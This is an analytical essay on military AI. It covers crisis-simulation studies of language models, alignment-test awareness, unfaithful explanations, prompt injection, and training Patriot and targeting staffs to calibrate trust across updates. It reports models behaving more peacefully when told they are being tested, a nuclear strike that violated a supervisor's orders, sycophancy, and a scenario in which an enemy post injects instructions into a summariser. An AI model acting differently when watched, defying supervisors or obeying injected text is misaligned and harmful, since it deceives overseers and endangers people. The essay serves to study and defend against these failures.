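In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. He then kept the forecasts the same and added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." This should not have mattered, but it lowered every model's average rating, and the overall average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. For nine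 models, civilian casualties replaced the chance of success as the most important factor.

This is a problem for a military that tests models before buying them, because a model may behave more peacefully in a test that is obviously about safety than it will in ordinary use. Chupilkin's sentence was unusually blunt, however, and a subtler hint might have less effect.

### From the 2024 crisis simulations to Payne's

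Concern about language models in a crisis began with experiments on models that are now obsolete. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had off-the-shelf models play national leaders in simulated crises. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes how the researchers scored escalation over time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. It also cites a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

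In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games, totaling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2's record | No deadline | Deadline |
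|---|---|---|
| Games won against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Typical peak escalation (1,000 is all-out nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached at least tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

A staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. The evidence is limited because there were few games. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change in the model's behavior.

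GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme moves, and the rule raised them to the maximum. Some of Payne's footnotes wrongly list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. Gemini did choose all-out war once.

No model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the available options involved one. That would be a serious defect in an adviser, since backing down is sometimes a commander's best option. But it may have more to do with the models playing to win a game. In Jensen and colleagues' test, where models recommended an action instead of competing against a rival, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" 58 percent of the time.

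### Explanations that leave out the real cause

A language model explains its answer the same way it writes everything else, by predicting words. The explanation is more text, not a record of the calculation that produced the answer. Chupilkin cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues that found models' explanations can omit cues that affected their answers.

Suppose a staff officer lists three plans for a model to rank, and the model ranks the second one highest partly because of its place in the list. The reason given in the output is that this plan has the shortest supply line. That may be true, but if the officer reordered the list, the model might rank another plan highest and give its surprise value as the reason.

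Jensen and colleagues measured this kind of influence. They shuffled the options, so a model that ignored their order would have picked the second of two about half the time. On questions about arms control, Llama 4 Maverick picked it 65 percent of the time. If position decided some answers and had no effect on the rest, it decided about 30 percent of all the answers. The models also gave a short reason for each choice. When position decided the answer, a reason that mentioned only the policy's merits would have been incomplete. Jensen and colleagues don't report how many reasons mentioned the order.

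A model can also write a good reason for caution that has no visible effect on its decision. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then, on the same turn, escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

Written reasoning can still be useful. Li and colleagues found that models broke the laws of war less often when they had to set out their reasoning before recommending an action. In MA-Bench, though, raising five models' reasoning effort changed their scores only slightly and in no consistent direction. Reasoning may also improve an answer without showing what produced it. To find that out, an investigator would have to repeat the question many times, changing one detail at a time, as with a learned classifier.

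### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the officer's request and the source documents together as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from other text. An enemy can exploit this by putting instructions into a document the model will read, a technique called *prompt injection*.

Suppose a staff uses a model to summarize thousands of intercepted messages and social-media posts each morning. An enemy unit publishes a post that instructs any software summarizing it to describe the eastern crossing as undefended. If the model follows this instruction, the officer sees a normal-looking summary with a false sentence in it. The enemy doesn't need to break into the headquarters network, because the staff brings the post in. Wood and colleagues describe how Palantir's MetaConstellation already draws on social-media posts, so enemies can write some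 of the input to such software.

An instruction hidden in one document could affect how a language model treats every other document in the same batch. Enemies have always tried to deceive radar, but a jammer could only distort what Patriot measured. It couldn't make the computer ignore other tracks or word a report differently.

The military benchmarks don't report how often this failure occurs. WARBENCH includes contradictory intelligence and MA-Bench includes unconfirmed reports, but neither describes a test with hidden commands. A model could therefore score well on both and still follow commands hidden in an enemy's post. A headquarters can limit the danger by processing outside material separately from its own orders and having someone read the original of any report that a decision depends on.

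### Using a model as a critic

A language model that can write a persuasive case for a plan can also write one against it. A junior officer may hesitate to tell a general that his plan is bad, but the Wavell Room essay points out that a language model has no fear of its commander and no career to protect. Without revealing the general's preference, a staff could ask a fresh copy of the model to list the plan's weaknesses and the evidence the plan overlooks.

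Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment supports this idea. Although the chatbot favored participants' first leanings, talking to it moved their choices away from those leanings on average. The gap between people who first leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow. Even the extra-sycophantic version did not detectably widen the gap compared with no chatbot.

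The likely reason is that the chatbot still raised many opposing arguments. It gave 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Together with the 29-point gap, that implies it raised a typical supporting argument about 75 percent of the time and a typical opposing one about 46 percent of the time. A 46 percent chance of seeing an opposing argument is a big improvement for someone who hadn't thought of it.

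Moving away from a first leaning helps only if the leaning was wrong. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Participants also became more confident. Defense One reports a less encouraging result from a Princeton study, in which talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

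MA-Bench suggests that a language model used as a military critic would often miss points that it has to infer. On average, the models included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner had to infer. They included only 31 percent of the points that required anticipating what a commander would need to know before deciding.

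A critic with those limits could still help. Suppose a staff overlooks 30 important judgments and the model finds a third of them. The plan then has 20 gaps instead of 30. But the model will find fewer if it tends to overlook the same things as the staff. MA-Bench can't show how much their oversights overlap because it has no human briefs for comparison.

A model told to criticize will probably find something wrong with every plan, even a good one. The staff then learns nothing about a plan from the mere fact that the model objected, and has to judge each objection on its content. If the model cites a particular report that the bridge is washed out, an officer can open the report and check. But if it writes only that the plan underestimates the enemy, the officer has little to check and may be persuaded just by good prose.

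## Can training keep trust calibrated when the system changes?

An officer who uses the same language model every day for a year may learn which of its objections deserve checking. When the supplier replaces the model, some of that knowledge becomes wrong, and the officer can't easily tell which part. Patriot crews face a milder version of this problem when the Army occasionally upgrades their software. The Army has spent years trying to retrain those crews, with mixed results.

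### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley does not oppose highly automated weapons. He thinks a military can use them prudently if it meets three requirements.

The first is that users accept that the system can be wrong. The Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system, so they had little reason to learn where it made mistakes.

The second is expertise, which crews build through hands-on practice with "tough cases" that stretch their skill and their understanding of the system. Patriot courses before the war were too short for this. They aimed to certify crews for the unit's rotation, and units judged crews largely by whether they followed set procedures correctly.

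Hawley thought such drills made crews brittle in the same way as the software. A drill teaches a fixed response to a fixed cue, and Patriot's classification rules worked the same way. The Army needed people in the shelter for cases that the rules handled badly, but a crew that had practiced only ordinary cases was no better prepared for the difficult ones than the computer. Drills are still useful for procedures such as loading IFF codes. The battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded its Mode 1 codes.

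Hawley's third requirement is that developers revise the system as they learn how people use it. He says specialists in his field give designers better advice once a prototype exists, so expert operators need to try prototypes while engineers can still change them.

AI developers can meet the third requirement more easily than Patriot's engineers could, because they can revise a model in weeks. But frequent revisions make the first two harder to meet, because crews learn from experience when to trust a system, and their experience with an earlier version may mislead them about the current one.

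### What the Army changed after 2003

By 2017 Hawley could list several improvements. He thought the most important was that the Army now accepted that Patriot was not always right. The Army had also added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors taught trainees how to query the system to check a label.

The Army changed the equipment too. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes Weapon Safe, a feature that prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. It replaced the improvised practice of putting launchers on standby. If his account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, Weapon Safe could have prevented it, because an order to get ready would not have been enough to launch a missile.

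His team was mildly surprised to find that such design changes created more training work. Each one altered how crews used the system, so crews had more to learn.

The team also tried a different teaching method, *deliberate practice*, with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. In this method, trainees work on particular skills while an expert watches and corrects them. Hawley reports good results but gives no figures, and his team was judging its own project. Units could later get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

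In 2017 he wrote that courses were still not much longer and that most of the changes were additions to old lesson plans. In the mid-2000s an American officer could qualify to run a Patriot engagement after about eight months, half of it on the job. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, including time served in a unit, and an American air traffic controller handling long-distance flights needed 28 to 40. The Israeli requirement shows that another military using the same weapon thought the job took much longer to learn, though it doesn't prove that Israeli crews were better at catching false labels.

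The Army's personnel system also seldom left soldiers in a job long enough even to become competent, which Hawley says takes an operator several years of full-time work. After a Patriot test, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, wrote that Patriot required "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard."

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) later interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The 15 interviewed as operators averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, compared with 13 years for the eight interviewed as trainers. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9, while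 automation bias had the second lowest, 3.0.

Most of the soldiers said the Army had warned them so thoroughly about automation bias that they wouldn't simply go along with the computer. That may mean the reforms worked, but people are poor judges of their own biases. Air-defense warrant officers, who are technical specialists, ranked automation bias higher than the other soldiers did, but the groups were too small for a proper statistical comparison.

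The top and near-bottom problems are also connected. An operator who doesn't know that a maintenance fault can distort the radar picture has no reason to question the picture, however many warnings about trust he has heard. The soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, because formal training concentrated on procedures. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system does something as well as how to operate it. Critics asked for something similar after the 2003 shootdowns, 16 years earlier.

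The Army plans to add four battalions to its hard-pressed Patriot force, enlarging it by about a quarter (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*). If the Army spread its experienced soldiers evenly across the larger force, newcomers would fill one position in five, not counting replacements for soldiers who leave.

Changes to soldiers' jobs could help or hurt training. Task & Purpose reports a new specialty of about 300 soldiers who will repair air-defense equipment. In the mid-2000s, maintenance took up more than half of the initial course for enlisted Patriot operators, so handing repairs to specialists could free time for practicing air battles. But Small Wars Journal describes a consolidation that requires air-defense crews to cross-train and says each soldier now has "double the cognitive workload." It warns that crews in the Middle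 East may not be able to make time for the extra training without weakening the defenses they operate.

### Why a better model can produce worse results

A crew needs to know in which situations a model makes mistakes, as well as its average accuracy, so that they can check its labels in those situations and save time on the rest. An update can raise the average while moving the mistakes to situations the crew does not check.

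Suppose a staff uses software to label vehicles in 1,000 drone images, half from open country and half from towns. (The numbers are invented.) The old version is right 96 percent of the time in open country and 80 percent in towns. The staff has learned this, so it checks every town image, catching nine out of ten mistakes, and accepts the open-country labels without checking them. The new version is right 90 percent of the time in open country and 96 percent in towns. Its overall accuracy is 93 percent, up from 88.

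| | Old version | New version, same habits | New version, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in open country | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong labels in towns | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Images the staff checks | Towns | Towns | Open country |
| Wrong labels that get through | 30 | 52 | 25 |

The new model makes 50 fewer mistakes, but the staff misses 22 more until it changes its habits. Once the staff is retrained, it does better than before with the same amount of checking. Such a shift is plausible, since Shaya's radar network improved on average after retraining but got much worse on the vehicle types he had left out.

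The example also gives a rule for deciding whether staff should retrain before installing an update. In each situation, the number of mistakes that get through equals the number of labels multiplied by the model's error rate and the share of errors that staff miss. If an update doesn't raise the error rate in any situation, and people check as carefully as before, the total can't rise, so the staff could install the update at once and retrain later. If the error rate rises in any important situation, the staff should retrain first or turn off the labels for that situation until they have retrained.

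Carmakers already send updates to people who have had no training on them. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its Autosteer controls might not prevent drivers from misusing the feature. The remedy was a software update that added alerts and came with a written summary drivers could skip, but no training or test. Regulators opened a new investigation the following April. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which people who first drove with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems. A crew might carry its trust from one version to the next, even in situations where the new version is worse.

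They recommend that organizations create qualification and, where appropriate, requalification programs for users, but they don't describe what a requalification would involve.

### A training cycle

Here is one way to do it, using the staff that labels vehicles.

1. *Collect cases with known answers.* The staff gathers 600 images for which it has established the right label without using the model, 300 from each setting. It includes hard cases, such as civilian trucks parked beside military ones. It keeps the set away from the model's developers, because a model trained on these images would look better than it is. It also adds new cases regularly, since trainees start to recognize an exercise after about three runs and play to the script.

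2. *Test the people with seeded errors.* Each analyst judges 100 labeled images, of which 20 have wrong labels. Where possible, these are mistakes the current version really makes, because errors invented by an instructor may be easier to spot. The analyst also judges some images without any labels. Michael Brode, whose 2025 thesis appears in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, argues that operators should train both with and without automation so that they know when to override it and can work if it fails.

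3. *Explain every mistake soon afterwards.* The instructor shows the analyst what should have raised doubt. A learned model has no readable rule to point to, so the instructor shows a group of similar errors and lets the analyst look for what they have in common. The analyst also hears about correct labels that he rejected.

4. *Repeat the check after every update.* The new version first labels all 600 images without any people involved. In open country its mistakes rise from about 12 to 30, which tells the staff what to practice. With only 30 open-country images, the rise would be from about one mistake to three, which could easily be chance. The analysts then practice on images that the old version labeled correctly and the new one doesn't, and take a fresh test.

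A test with 20 wrong labels is fairly rough. If passing requires catching at least 17, an analyst who normally catches 90 percent of wrong labels will fail 13 percent of the time, and one who normally catches only 70 percent will pass 11 percent of the time. Adding more wrong labels would make the test more accurate but also longer.

The exercise contains far more mistakes than the analysts would see at work, so it may make them too suspicious. An exercise with realistic error rates would take much longer. If one label in 100 were wrong, an analyst would have to judge about 2,000 labels to see 20 errors. A unit could use the concentrated exercise to teach people what the mistakes look like, and an occasional long session to check whether they still notice them when mistakes are rare. Air-defense crews should do both in a simulator, because a false track planted on a live console could get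 someone killed.

The training time depends mostly on how often the model changes. At three minutes per image, including the discussion, 100 images take five hours. Monthly updates would take 60 hours of each analyst's year, and weekly updates 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Most units couldn't spare that much time, so they would have to combine several updates into one or keep the same version for a whole deployment. Delaying an update leaves known faults in place, so an urgent repair might justify an exception.

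Language models need a wider set of tests. The staff should ask each question several times, in different words, and with and without a hint of the answer the commander prefers. The staff should also treat a change in the standing instructions as an update, because instructions alone can make a model much more sycophantic. Omissions were the main problem with the briefs in MA-Bench, so an instructor should also delete an important fact from a good brief and see whether the officer goes back to the documents and finds it.

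Training can't keep trust calibrated if a supplier changes the model without telling anyone. A contract can require the supplier to give notice, describe the change, and keep the old version available until the staff has finished training on the new one.

### What units that use AI need now

If officials are right that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike, an afternoon exercise with a few outdated records that Maven didn't flag could have corrected that belief.

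Palantir's newer tools for rechecking intelligence could make strikes safer, but users will have to learn how much to trust a target record when the new tools raise no warning. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of 1,000 target records are wrong and reviewers catch nine of them, leaving one mistaken strike. A new tool that catches eight of the ten would reduce that to an average of 0.2 mistaken strikes if reviewers kept checking as carefully as before and tended to miss different mistakes from the tool. If reviewers stopped checking and relied on the tool instead, there would be two mistaken strikes, twice as many as before the tool was added.

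A Pentagon-wide AI course could explain automation bias and invented sources, but it couldn't teach a particular staff where the current version of its AI system makes mistakes. The staff has to learn that from its own cases.

The Army is also changing who does this work. On 1 October 2026, its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to expand its career fields for unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review. The guidance also creates autonomous units in branches such as aviation and armor and speeds up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would authorize a robotics command with its own career fields and authority over operational testing.

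Dedicated career fields could help with the job rotation Hawley criticizes, since people who stay in one specialty have longer to build expertise. But Patriot operators already had their own specialty, and they still didn't stay at the console long enough to become fully proficient. A career field helps only if the Army lets its members keep doing the same work. A robotics career field may also leave out many people who use AI, such as intelligence analysts who work with Maven.

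The training also has to be ready when the equipment arrives. If the Army meets its 2028 goal but trains operators in about eight months, as it once did for Patriot officers, many of the first crews will have little experience. Developers may also change the systems most often during this period.

### Can anyone be "adequately trained"?

Kahn thinks militaries could become better than companies at managing the risks of AI, because they can test systems, write doctrine and train their people rigorously, and they have decades of experience with automation. An army can order its soldiers to take an exam after each update, which a carmaker can't require of its customers.

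For years, Hawley has watched an army with all these advantages fail to use them. He also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervisory control of a complex system. Simulators are of limited help because the most dangerous situations are the hardest to simulate.

Knowing a system's weaknesses and staying alert are partly separate problems. Training can teach a crew where a system makes mistakes, and the soldiers interviewed in 2019 thought crews most needed this kind of knowledge. There is less reason to think training can keep someone alert all night. Patriot operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, and Drzymala and colleagues note that crews seldom practice such long watches at home.

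A military could measure the two problems separately by giving a crew the same kind of test twice, once when it is rested and once, without warning, late in a long simulated watch. If the crew caught 18 of 20 errors when rested but only 10 when tired, more training on the software would probably help little. Shorter watches might help more, and so might a feature like Weapon Safe that stops the system from firing while nobody is paying attention.

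Testing would also give "adequately trained" a definite meaning: a particular crew catches enough errors with a particular version of the system, in specified situations, after a specified number of hours on watch. The certificate would expire when any of those conditions changed. If no practical amount of training could get a crew to that standard, a commander would have to restrict the automatic mode to situations in which the system needs less supervision, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

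Kahn's optimism is more convincing for staffs that review fixed targets, because they have time to use what they have learned. Air-defense crews may have only seconds, which makes Hawley's doubts more convincing for them. But a targeting staff's software may also change more often than Patriot's, and the military can't command the company that updates the model as it commands its own people. Unless the military controls when updates arrive, its staffs may keep qualifying on versions they no longer use.
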